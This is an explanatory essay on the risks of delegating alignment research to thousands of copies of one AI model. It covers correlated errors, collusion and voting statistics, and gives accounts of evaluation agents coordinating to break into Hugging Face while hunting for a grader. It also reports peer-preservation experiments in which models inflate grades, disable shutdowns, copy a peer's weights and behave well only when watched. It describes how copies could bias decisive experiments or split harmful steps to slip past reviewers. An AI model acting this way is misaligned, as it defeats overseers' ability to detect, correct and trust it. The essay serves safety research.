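The simplest way to avoid mistakes in combining findings is to combine fewer of them. If one experiment could prove that the next model isn't scheming, there would be nothing to combine. Without such an experiment, an agent could select the few papers that matter most and base the assessment on those. But people would then have to trust the agent's choice of papers, which is also hard to supervise.

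*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes a variation called compactification. An agent would occasionally produce a few new research outputs designed to capture as much as possible of the findings from a large body of research. A separate agent would see only these outputs and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score, which developers could train agents to improve. Human reviewers could then check a handful of results instead of thousands.

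This would make it easier for people to keep up with the research and to ask what the main results depend on, but it wouldn't necessarily expose a shared assumption. If the original papers all make the same mistake, a summary that predicts their conclusions perfectly will probably repeat it. And if the agent making the predictions is a copy of the one that wrote the summary, it may fill in the assumption itself. The summary could then score well without stating the assumption, which is what reviewers most need to see.

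Another proposal, from safety-case engineering, is to use a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram of claims, with arrows that show which claims depend on which others and a probability for each claim given the ones it depends on. The ten-paper example is a simple network in which one assumption and the question of scheming both point to ten findings. Including the assumption in the diagram gives an answer of about 9%, compared with 0.0017% without it. The network keeps people from forgetting the dependencies they know about and makes their estimates open to criticism, but it doesn't help with dependencies that nobody has thought of.

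The most ambitious proposals are for scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise work too difficult for them to judge directly. Many of these methods divide a question into smaller ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim, and a person judges only the step on which they disagree. This works well for arguments like proofs, where the conclusion holds if every step does. But the parts of an overall safety assessment are probabilities, and a person who has judged each one correctly still needs to know how they are related to combine them. Bowkis and his co-authors argue that existing methods have no satisfactory way to do this.

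Some of the smaller questions remain difficult. For example, experts may also disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a much larger one. Dividing up the assessment helps as long as the smaller questions are easier than the original one, and nobody yet knows how often they are in alignment research.

Developers could also train agents on related tasks that are easier to grade and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent is learning to predict a poor measure of it. Developers also can't find out whether the skill has carried over unless someone can grade the harder task.

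To make progress on these problems, researchers need tasks that are hard to supervise but have known answers. The paper suggests tasks that only experts can judge, and research projects finished too recently to be in a model's training data. Researchers could then measure whether agents combine correlated evidence correctly, or have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another uses agents to look for them.

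### How far the argument goes

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes a mostly conceptual argument. It explains how a convincing but false assessment could come about, and recommends experiments to measure how often this would happen. It gives good reason to think the failure is possible, but little basis for estimating how likely it is.

The ten-paper example doesn't depend on AI either. Ten human research groups could all rely on the persona selection model, just as generations of physicists relied on the aether, and their findings would support the conclusion no more strongly than those of ten agents. Human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods and concepts. Bowkis and his co-authors list both as sources of correlation, alongside the agents themselves. Their case against delegation therefore depends on automation making shared errors more common or harder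 to find than they already are. Their five reasons make this plausible, but if the difference is small, a company that has humans do the work will face much the same problem and make slower progress.

One critic of the paper thought it exaggerated the danger of overconfidence. People who delegate work usually know that it may contain mistakes, so they trust it less. On this view, companies will end up with millions of AI-written papers that look as good as human ones but persuade people no more than a few thousand human papers would. The main harm would be wasted effort, because decision-makers would stay close to their earlier beliefs.

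This is a reasonable prediction, but it matters how people apply the discount. If a sceptical reviewer treats each of the ten findings as favouring safety by only 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, the estimated probability of scheming is about 1.7%, still well below 9%. Ten more papers would bring it down to 0.03%. Enough papers will eventually outweigh even a large discount on each one. The reviewer needs to limit how much all of them together can count, and a few thousand papers treated as independent would exceed any sensible limit.

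Another reader, who works on verifying physical systems, thought the hard part of the problem was smaller than the paper implies. Engineers have methods for measuring how many of the relevant situations a test programme has covered and for finding ones it has missed. These methods could make part of the overall judgement checkable. The reader conceded that they don't help with combining correlated evidence.

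The argument is also weaker if a mistaken assessment doesn't lead directly to an irreversible step. A company could first deploy the new model to a small group of users, monitor it closely, and deny it access to the systems it would need to do serious harm. The company would then be more likely to notice in time that its assessment was too optimistic. This helps less if the model is scheming, because it could behave well until the restrictions end.

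Despite these concerns, Irving and Pfau helped to launch Resolution in June 2026, a nonprofit that plans to invest heavily in automating alignment research. They wrote that they were "not confident that automation will work in time", even without scheming. They plan to combine experiments with mathematical theory, so that a false result has to pass two different kinds of check. In the ten-paper example, splitting the findings between two unrelated assumptions reduced the probability of scheming from about 9% to about 1%. Theory could provide a similar benefit if it fails for different reasons than experiments do, but a proof and an experiment can both rest on the same mistaken definition of an aligned model. Resolution's founders also expect their proofs to cover only simplified models of AI systems, and therefore to need experimental support.

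## The case that copies may act together

The agents that Bowkis and his co-authors describe ignore one another, and they err in the same direction only because they share weights and training. But copies could also coordinate. They could divide up work, as developers train some agents to do, or collude against the people overseeing them.

### Reacting alike, exchanging messages, predicting one another

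Suppose again that thousands of copies leave failed runs out of their plots. They may just be reacting in the same way, in which case each would leave them out even if it were the only copy running.

Copies could also exchange messages. One might write in a shared log that the failed runs would make their successor look unsafe, and ask the others to leave those runs out. Exchanging messages requires a channel, which people can look for, read and close.

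Copies may be able to act together without communicating if each can predict what the others will do. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the information desk, because each expects the other to think of it. A copy can make a better prediction than the friends can, because it can work out what it would do in another copy's place, and the other copy has the same weights. Suppose a copy would hide a bad result only if most of the others did too, since hiding one result among thousands achieves nothing. It can treat its own choice as evidence of theirs, whereas a human researcher would have to guess what thousands of colleagues were going to do.

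Copies can't predict one another perfectly, because they have different prompts, tasks and memories, and there is usually some randomness in what a model writes. If a copy predicts any other copy correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, a plan that needs ten others to act as predicted works about 90% of the time. A plan that needs 100 others works about 37% of the time, and one that needs 1,000 almost never works. But a plan that needs only 900 out of 1,000 is practically certain to succeed. Silent coordination is therefore much more reliable when a large majority is enough than when every copy has to play its part. A large majority would be enough if, for example, a company adopted whichever training method looked best in most of the charts its copies made.

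Copies that react alike and copies that predict one another can leave identical logs. Researchers could try to distinguish them by changing what they tell a copy about the others. If a copy drops the failed runs even when it has good reason to think it is working alone, it isn't relying on other copies to do the same.

### Choosing steps for their joint effect

Copies that share an error will make it in unimportant experiments as well as important ones. If they all drop every run with a spike in the loss, for example, a reviewer has many chances to notice.

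Copies that coordinate can choose which experiments to bias. If the decision to release the next model depends mainly on six of 10,000 experiments, copies that know this can bias those six and do flawless work on the rest. A reviewer who checks a random sample of 20 then has only about a 1.2% chance of drawing any of the six, and might see nothing wrong even after drawing one.

Copies can also divide a harmful act into harmless parts. One copy changes a default setting in the plotting software so that failed runs no longer appear. Another, writing a summary, leaves out how many runs there were. A reviewer could reasonably approve either change, because the plot and the summary would normally each reveal what the other omits. Anyone assessing the stakes of one decision has to assume something about the others, and usually assumes they are ordinary. That assumption is wrong when another copy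 has chosen its step to complete the first copy's.

After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI warned that agents can combine security weaknesses into attack paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

Corrections may not last either. Leike would fix a shared error by changing the copies' instructions, which works well on a bad habit, but copies that are trying to reach a particular result could look for another way to do so. Christiano's condition covers this case, because it requires that all AI systems together be unable to do irreversible harm quickly. Checking that condition, however, means assessing what the copies could achieve by acting together.

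All of this assumes that copies share an aim, know which experiments matter and can rely on one another not to tell. There are good reasons to doubt each assumption.

### Drexler's case against collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that people too readily imagine that advanced AI systems will all take the same side. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he reprints an argument from his 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that people can get trustworthy answers from systems they don't trust if they arrange those systems so that collusion is a losing strategy. Some systems propose answers and others criticise them, as human auditors and competitors do, so a lie goes undetected only if every critic that could expose it stays silent.

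If 100 critics each have an independent 5% chance of exposing a lie, the chance that at least one exposes it is 99.4%. A large group is therefore hard to keep quiet even if nearly all its members are willing to lie.

Drexler lists six conditions that tend to disrupt collusion. The right-hand column applies them to a fleet of research copies, which he doesn't do himself.

| Condition that disrupts collusion | Does it hold for 10,000 copies of one model? |
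|---|---|
| Many actors | Yes, although only the copies working on decisive results may need to take part |
| Collusion fails unless it is complete | Only if a single dissenting report can stop a release |
| Actors with different histories and opposed objectives | No for their training; prompts can give them opposed roles |
| Restricted communication | Possible, but copies that share code and findings give much of it up |
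| One-off decisions, with little view of what others do | Partly, if each copy starts afresh and cannot see the others' logs |
| No shared knowledge of the strategic situation | Doubtful, since each copy can infer a lot about the others from itself |

The biggest problem is the copies' lack of diversity, because having many of them helps only to the extent that they might decide differently. If 100 copies with the same prompt see the same lie, they will tend to make the same choice about whether to expose it. If each has a 5% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 99.4% when they decide independently, but only 5% in the extreme case where they all decide alike.

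Developers can give copies opposed objectives by telling some to write reports and others to criticize them. They could also reward copies for exposing one another. Drexler doesn't list such rewards separately, but he wants diverse critics, any one of which might disrupt a deception. Copies of one model share weights, so rewarding good criticism also teaches the writers what critics look for. This may improve the reports or make their faults harder to find.

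Separate memories are the easiest of these conditions to arrange. A copy that starts each task with no record of earlier tasks can't return a favour or punish a copy that reported it. Drexler's argument is strongest for systems like this, which answer one question at a time, and weaker for agents that work on a project for days, keep notes and build on each other's code.

The usual objection to Drexler is that if twenty systems far more intelligent than people would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, they will probably find a way to cooperate, perhaps one that nobody planned for. Drexler considers the claim that advanced systems will inevitably collude ill-founded. He sees intelligence as a capability that developers can build into many separate tools, which don't need lasting aims of their own.

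For automated researchers at roughly human level, this dispute about superintelligence matters less than how companies deploy them. Drexler says that his conditions are practical and often worth meeting for other reasons, since varied proposals and critics produce better answers. He is probably right, but running thousands of copies of the best available model on shared servers is also practical, and it fails to meet several of his conditions.

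### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI started a set of evaluations in which it launched tens of thousands of agents. It meant each agent to work alone and had restricted communication. Within a week, hundreds of them had jointly broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had set up. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

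This was a cyber evaluation, not alignment research. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret piece of text. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, the test has 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were from this unsolved group.

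The agents all installed software from the same internal server. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible used this server to leave a note asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents also organised themselves. While it was active, one agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Agents agreed on words for claiming a job, putting it on hold and vetoing a plan. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. The investigators saw little sign of free-riding.

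On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. The attack began in earnest the next day, and about 700 agents took part. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer, the program that would grade their work, so that they could get passing marks on impossible tasks. They had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers. When asked to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. OpenAI's report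 puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents wanted to pass a test, and nobody found a plan to gain power or protect a successor.

The habit of working together seems to have come from training. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. The company believes the research model generalised from this to improvised channels, and that further training rewarded it for doing so. If so, a skill taught on purpose can lead models to coordinate even if they have no hidden aims.

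Copies also reacted alike before they exchanged any messages. One agent founded the main board without knowing that another group of agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. Agents often understood very terse notes from strangers straight away. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, sharing weights made the channel more useful to them than it would have been to an equally large group of different models.

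Acting together did not protect the agents from shared errors. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and hundreds of them worked for days on ways around this check, which did not exist as far as the investigators could tell.

#### Isolation that did not hold

Anyone assessing these agents one at a time would have assumed that they couldn't communicate. OpenAI had reasons to doubt this well before July. During training in May, agents had left notes for each other on the same kind of server, and an internal team had seen some of this activity by late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an improvised message board, but they advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI wiped the server in early July and restarted its evaluations, and a new message board appeared within two days. The company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, almost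 a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

In Christiano's terms, the retraining lag k includes all the decisions made between the first notes and the correction, a period of more than two months in this case. Individual staff had seen pieces of the problem, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the communication.

#### The agents that stayed out

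Of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 500 didn't take part in the attack. This shows that copies of one model don't all do the same thing, even when they share a channel. Tens of thousands of other agents never joined the board.

The attack is much weaker evidence that copies will restrain one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined in and only about 50 stayed out. Many of the other 450 or so agents that stayed out may never have had much opportunity to join. Wijk and colleagues describe just one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined outright. Many others noted that the attack was outside the scope of their task and carried on.

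The agents showed some restraint. One found that it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but it asked the board for consent first. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it.

But no agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. If each of the 700 participants had had a 1% chance of reporting the attack, independently of the rest, the chance of no reports would have been less than 0.1%. Drexler's argument relies on at least one copy defecting, but in this case either almost no copy was inclined to report the attack or their inclinations were far from independent. Some of the agents that considered reporting it saw no way to do it, so an obvious reporting channel might have changed the outcome.

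The investigators could not read most of the material themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation* called the terms of access "extremely restrictive". But the investigators wrote that, except where they said otherwise, the redactions had not removed anything important to their conclusions.

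It is hard to know how much of this would carry over to alignment research. ExploitGym asks agents to break into systems, and many of those agents had impossible tasks and very large computing budgets. In a later test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. Ordinary research agents would probably behave better, but they also share servers and sometimes get impossible tasks, and developers want them to work well together.

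### Models that protect other models

The agents at OpenAI had something to gain from cooperating. In other experiments this year, models helped another model even though their instructions gave them no reason to.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The model being tested, called the critic, gets an ordinary office task that affects another AI agent, its peer. In one scenario, the critic has to grade the peer's work, and a low grade means the peer will be shut down. In another, it has to move files off a server that is about to close, and its instructions imply leaving the peer's weights behind. The critic also learns how well the two have worked together, as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

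All eight models sometimes protected the peer. They inflated its grade, disabled the shutdown, copied its weights to another server, or behaved differently when they expected people to be watching. The highest rate was 99%. Models did it more for peers that had been cooperative, but also for some that had not. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, points out in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt didn't mention protecting peers.

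*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated the main experiments on five of the models. It mostly confirmed that models protect a peer more when they have good relations with it, but it didn't confirm the size of the effect. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash were more than 20 points off. Potter's team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. In both studies, a small language model scored many of the transcripts, and one reader found the replication's results hard to interpret without seeing the transcripts. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly solid, but a figure like 99% shouldn't be taken as a stable property of any model.

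The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low grade. Across the four models tested, the models didn't protect the AI agent significantly more or less than the human. This counts against the idea that models are especially loyal to other AI systems. They may just avoid giving a grade that has serious consequences for a human or AI they have worked with.

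These experiments also don't show coordination, because the peer does nothing and the critic isn't adjusting to anyone. But when a company uses copies to check other copies, leniency can do harm without any agreement between them. Copies reviewing the evidence on whether the next model is safe would share an error if each were a little too generous because a bad verdict would block that model's release.

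Training may not remove the tendency. The replication followed an open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The rates of the four kinds of protective behaviour added up to about the same total at each stage (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points). But from the first stage to the last, copying weights fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. Developers who had measured only the copying of weights would have concluded that training was working. The result comes from one model with seven billion parameters, far smaller than those companies use for research, and nobody has yet shown the same shift in a large model.

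Companies could reduce the temptation by not telling reviewers what depends on their verdicts, which is close to Drexler's condition that actors should lack shared knowledge of the strategic situation. A copy grading a single experiment may not need to know which model the result concerns. It would be much harder to hide this from a copy writing the overall safety assessment of its own successor.

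## When shared errors change the risk, and when they do not

A defender of delegation can accept that copies make the same mistakes but deny that this makes their work more dangerous. If the total harm is just the sum of the harms from each mistake, its expected value depends on how often each copy is wrong, not on whether the copies are wrong at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 copies each make one decision, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If the errors are independent, the expected number of errors is 10. If instead a single cause makes all the copies fail together 1% of the time, and none fails otherwise, the expected number is still 10. If every error wastes an hour, the expected loss is ten hours in both cases.

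The arithmetic is right, and *low stakes alignment* seems to support the objection, since Christiano's total shortfall is a sum over single decisions. But the size of each loss depends on what the other copies do. In the example of the 10,000 plots, one more flattering plot mattered only if it completed a majority.

### Thresholds and irreversible steps

Although the expected number of errors is the same in both cases, the range of possible outcomes is very different.

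| 1,000 copies, each wrong 1% of the time | Independent errors | One fully shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the average) | about 3 | about 100 |
| Chance of no errors at all | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 50 errors | practically zero | 1% |
| Average of the squared number of errors | 110 | 10,000 |

Suppose a safety assessment draws on 1,000 findings, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and can tolerate 50 wrong findings but not many more. If the errors are independent, the assessment will almost never reach the wrong conclusion, but if a shared cause makes either all the findings wrong or none, it will do so 1% of the time. Correlation also matters if harm has no sharp threshold but grows faster than the number of errors, for instance because any two wrong findings seem to confirm each other. If harm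 grows with the square of the number of errors, the expected harm is about 90 times as large with the shared cause as with independent errors.

The point at which harm becomes irreversible is another kind of threshold. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to an enormous workforce. When delegation goes badly, he said, the workers may take the machinery the employer would have used to delegate to someone else, rather than just embezzle a little money. He was describing workers who turn against their employer, but honest errors can also remove the means of correction. If thousands of copies rewrite a company's tests and all leave out the same check, the company loses the test that would have revealed the mistake.

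Shared errors also make a good record less informative. When errors are independent, the company sees about ten mistakes in each round of decisions and learns how reliable its copies are, but with the shared cause it usually sees none. If the copies make one round of decisions a week, they have a 59% chance of getting through a year without an error. People who look only at that record will probably conclude that the copies are safer than they are.

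Correlation can also lower the risk. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of making an error that causes a disaster by itself, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Among 1,000 independent copies, at least one will almost certainly make the error, but if the copies always fail together, the chance of a disaster is only 1%. Anyone who assesses the stakes of each decision should notice this danger even without considering correlation, because a single decision can do all the harm.

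### Common-cause failures

Engineers have long had to deal with shared failures in safety equipment. A nuclear power plant has several emergency diesel generators so that it can cope if one fails, but the same bad repair can disable all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this a common-cause failure. The simplest model of it in the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) is the beta-factor model, which splits the probability Q that a component fails into two parts:

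Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures that affect only that component. The second covers failures that affect every component in the group, so β is the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from these shared failures.

If Q is 1% for each of the 1,000 copies and β is 0.1, all of them fail together with probability 0.1%. The expected number of errors is still about 10, with nine from separate failures and one from the rare joint failure. But almost all of the risk of more than 50 errors comes from the joint failure. If developers halve the independent part with better prompts, the expected number of errors falls from 10 to 5.5 and the copies look almost twice as reliable, but the chance that they all fail together is still 0.1%.

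The beta-factor model ignores causes that affect only some components. This is a serious gap for research copies, because a bad habit may appear only with certain prompts or tasks. Partial sharing can even be worse than full sharing. Suppose a cause makes exactly 51 of the 1,000 copies err. It can occur almost 20% of the time without raising the expected number of errors above 10. An assessment that tolerates 50 errors would then fail about one time in five, even though the correlation between any two copies would be only about 0.04. If all the copies erred together, the same expected number of errors would make the assessment fail one time in 100.

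For its own plant models, the NRC uses the more detailed alpha-factor model, which has a separate fraction for each number of components that fail together. NRC analysts work through an example with three diesel generators, each of which has a 2.7% chance of failing to keep running when needed. If the failures were independent, all three would fail about 0.002% of the time. Shared causes add about 0.01%, more than five times as much. The analysts base such fractions on a database of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021. To estimate β for its research agents, a company would have to build a similar record of their joint failures.

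In the generator example, the probability of a common-cause failure of the whole group rises from about 0.01% to 0.4% once one generator has failed, because whatever caused that failure may also affect the other two. In the simpler example with 1,000 copies, the probability that all of them have made a particular error rises from 0.1% to 10% once it is found in one copy. A reviewer who finds one wrongly omitted training run should therefore look for the same omission elsewhere before treating it as an isolated slip.

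NRC analysts keep the higher figure even if the other generators later pass a test, because they want to know how much danger the plant was in, and generators with a 0.4% chance of joint failure will nearly always pass. Copies of an AI researcher leave better evidence, since a reviewer can check the logs of 20 other copies to see whether they dropped similar runs. But 20 clean logs are only weak evidence against an error that appears in rare circumstances.

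### Random error and constant bias

A constant bias shared by all copies differs from correlated random error, though people often call both "correlated". Suppose 10,000 copies each estimate how many points a training method adds to a model's honesty score. Each estimate has an independent random error of about 10 points, plus the same upward bias of 1 point. Averaging the estimates divides the random error by the square root of 10,000, reducing it to about 0.1 points, but leaves the 1-point bias unchanged.

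In a single estimate, a reviewer could hardly notice the bias, because the random error is ten times as large. In an average of 100 estimates the two are equal, and in larger averages the bias dominates. The average of all 10,000 has a statistical margin of error of about ±0.2 points, but the bias makes it wrong by five times that much. Assessing the stakes of each decision separately tends to focus attention on the large random errors, which largely cancel out in the average.

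A constant bias doesn't show up in the error correlation r, which usually measures whether two copies' errors rise and fall together from one question to the next. If a bias makes both copies' estimates 1 point too high on every question, it doesn't vary, so r can be zero even though both copies are wrong in the same direction. Researchers need some questions with known answers to find the bias. They can then subtract it from the other estimates, as long as it is the same on the questions they can't check.

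Errors can also be highly correlated without any overall bias. For example, all the copies might overrate methods that resemble famous papers and underrate unfamiliar ones. Over thousands of methods, these errors may cancel, leaving the company about right on average. But asking more copies about any one method won't help, because they all make the same error about it. A company that divides its effort among many small projects can manage this problem, but the decision to release a model is a single one, with no other decisions to offset an error.

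### How many independent judges the copies are worth

The effective number measures how much correlation reduces the value of asking more copies. Suppose N copies judge the same question. Each judgement has variance v, the square of its standard deviation, and any two judgements have correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of N contributions from the single judgements and N(N − 1) contributions from pairs:

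variance of the sum = N · v + N(N − 1) · r · v

Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

v · (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The average of n independent judgements has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

When r is zero, n equals N. When r is positive and N grows, n approaches 1/r and can't exceed it.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an average r of about 0.68 between copies of the same small model on questions with two possible answers. The table includes that value and two lower ones.

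| Copies | Effective number at r = 0.01 | At r = 0.1 | At r = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 1.5 |

At the highest correlation, a company gains almost nothing by using 10,000 copies instead of ten. But the column for r = 0.01 may be more worrying, because a company could easily overlook such a weak correlation. At that level, 10,000 copies lose 99% of their value as judges, but ten copies lose less than a tenth, so a test with ten copies would suggest that they are nearly independent.

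The ceiling applies to judgements about one question, not to the amount of work that copies can do. If 10,000 copies each run an experiment that answers a different question, the company learns 10,000 things. It makes a mistake only when it treats 10,000 similar opinions about one question as 10,000 separate pieces of evidence, as in the example of the ten papers that all depended on one assumption.

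### Majority votes

Companies might hope to remove errors by letting copies vote. The classical argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors' errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows. For example, if 101 independent jurors are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

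*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) drops the assumption that jurors err independently. In its example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the hair, and none can think of an innocent explanation. A larger jury is more likely to reach the verdict that an ideal reader of the evidence would reach, which in this case is wrong. If the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, the majority's accuracy approaches 90% as jurors are added but never exceeds it. More competent jurors don't raise this limit, because they reach the ideal reader's verdict more reliably even when the evidence is misleading.

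Copies that review a plot without its failed runs are in the same position as those jurors. Reading the original logs would help, but the copies also share their training, which can lead them to misread good evidence. *Odds Law* (2026) covers both cases by treating everything the voters share as one hidden factor. If this factor makes the voters less accurate on some questions but still leaves each of them right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group will find the right answer. On questions where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

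For this reason, r alone doesn't determine how well a vote will work. Consider two fleets of 10,000 copies that vote on whether experimental results are sound. In fleet A, each copy is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 55% of the time on the rest. In fleet B, each copy is right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 35% of the time on the rest.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
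|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one copy | 75% | 75% |
| Error correlation r | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Effective number | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Accuracy of the majority | practically 100% | 80% |

A company that measured only accuracy and correlation couldn't tell the fleets apart. To do so, it would have to find the questions that most copies get wrong. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports the same result from earlier research, that sets of votes with identical pairwise correlations can produce majorities of very different accuracy.

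Correlation therefore affects juries less uniformly than the effective number suggests. In 1992, Krishna Ladha derived conditions on average competence and overall dependence under which a majority of correlated voters still does better than the average voter. He also found that groups whose errors tend to offset each other can be more accurate than independent voters, even if some members are poorly informed. Kaniovski (2008) showed that adding members to a jury with positively correlated votes can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size, after which further members help. He also found a family of cases in which correlation does not affect the jury's accuracy.

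Shared errors change how much companies gain by requiring more than a simple majority. Suppose ten copies review a research result, and each approves a bad result 10% of the time and rejects a good one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, six or more copies will approve a bad result only about 0.015% of the time, and requiring all ten to approve makes a false approval practically impossible. Requiring unanimity also rejects about 65% of good results, but that might be acceptable if one false approval would be disastrous.

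Now suppose that a tenth of the wrong approvals have a common cause that affects all ten reviewers. The reviewers will then approve a bad result together 1% of the time, whether the company requires six votes or ten. If the wrong rejections are still independent, requiring all ten votes still discards most of the good results, but it now barely lowers the chance of approving a bad one compared with requiring six.

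*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also concludes that dependence between errors can change the best voting rule. Its model, fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, could be used to choose suitable thresholds for cases it was not fitted to. Companies could use such a method where they know the right answers to enough past cases, but they have few such cases for judging whether a new model is scheming.

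### Assessing one shared error at a time

A company that wants to know whether it can delegate research should therefore assess each possible shared error as a whole, including constant biases. It needs to estimate how likely the copies are to share the error, how many decisions the error will affect before somebody finds and corrects it, and what those decisions will do jointly. If the probability is p, the number of decisions is n, and H(n) is the harm that n wrong decisions do together, the expected harm from that error is

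p · H(n)

A per-decision assessment multiplies the harm of one wrong decision by the number of decisions, using n · H(1) in place of H(n). This is correct when harm simply adds up.

The fleet of 10,000 copies makes a million decisions a day. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is about whether to drop a run with a spike in the loss, and there is a 10% chance that all the copies wrongly drop such runs. If people took 30 days to notice, the error would affect 30,000 decisions. If each wasted an hour, the total harm would be 30,000 hours, and the expected harm would be 3,000 hours. Assessing the decisions separately gives the same expected harm.

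If the 30,000 plots also lead the company to train its next model with a faulty method, the two assessments differ. H(30,000) now includes the consequences of using that method, while H(1) is still about an hour, because one misleading plot among thousands of accurate ones wouldn't have led the company to use it.

The number of decisions depends on the retraining lag, but the company also has to count decisions made while it fixes the problem. Similarly, NRC analysts normally include repair time when they calculate how long a fault exposed a plant to danger. A new prompt may take only minutes to stop copies from dropping more runs, but other copies may keep using the old plots until someone replaces them.

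With this method, the company can estimate p only for errors that somebody has thought of, so it still has to allow for unknown ones. And if the copies coordinate, n is a poor guide to the danger, because they can pick the few decisions that matter most.

For much research work, however, assessing each decision separately is good enough. Thousands of copies might each speed up a different program, with a separate test to check that the program still works. If they all choose a slightly inefficient method, the company pays a little more for computing each time, and these costs add up but cause nothing worse. Assessing decisions separately is also adequate if people reliably notice a shared error before it affects enough decisions to do joint harm, or if the evidence for an important decision comes from sources that don't share the error.

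A company can sometimes create these conditions. If it usually finds shared errors within 30 days, it could wait 60 days after finishing the research on a new model before releasing it, and use that time to redo any results that turn out to be wrong. The delay helps only if someone notices the errors.

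## How alike the errors of copies and related models are

How much shared errors matter depends on how often copies make mistakes on the same problems. Researchers usually measure this using questions with known answers. They run one model many times, or compare several models, and look at where the mistakes coincide.

Two copies working separately can't influence each other, so it may seem odd that their errors should be correlated at all. But copies have the same chance of getting a given question wrong, and that chance varies from question to question. Call it p, and let m be its average over all the questions. If the copies are otherwise independent, the error correlation between them is

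r = (variance of p) / (m · (1 − m))

The value r measures how much the question itself determines whether a copy fails. It is 0 for a model with a 30% chance of error on every question, and 1 for a model that always fails on the same 30% of questions and never on the others.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in 15 small models that made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Copies of a model shared its average error on each question, but after the study subtracted that average, the copies' remaining errors had almost no correlation (between −0.01 and 0.03).

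### Repeated runs of one model

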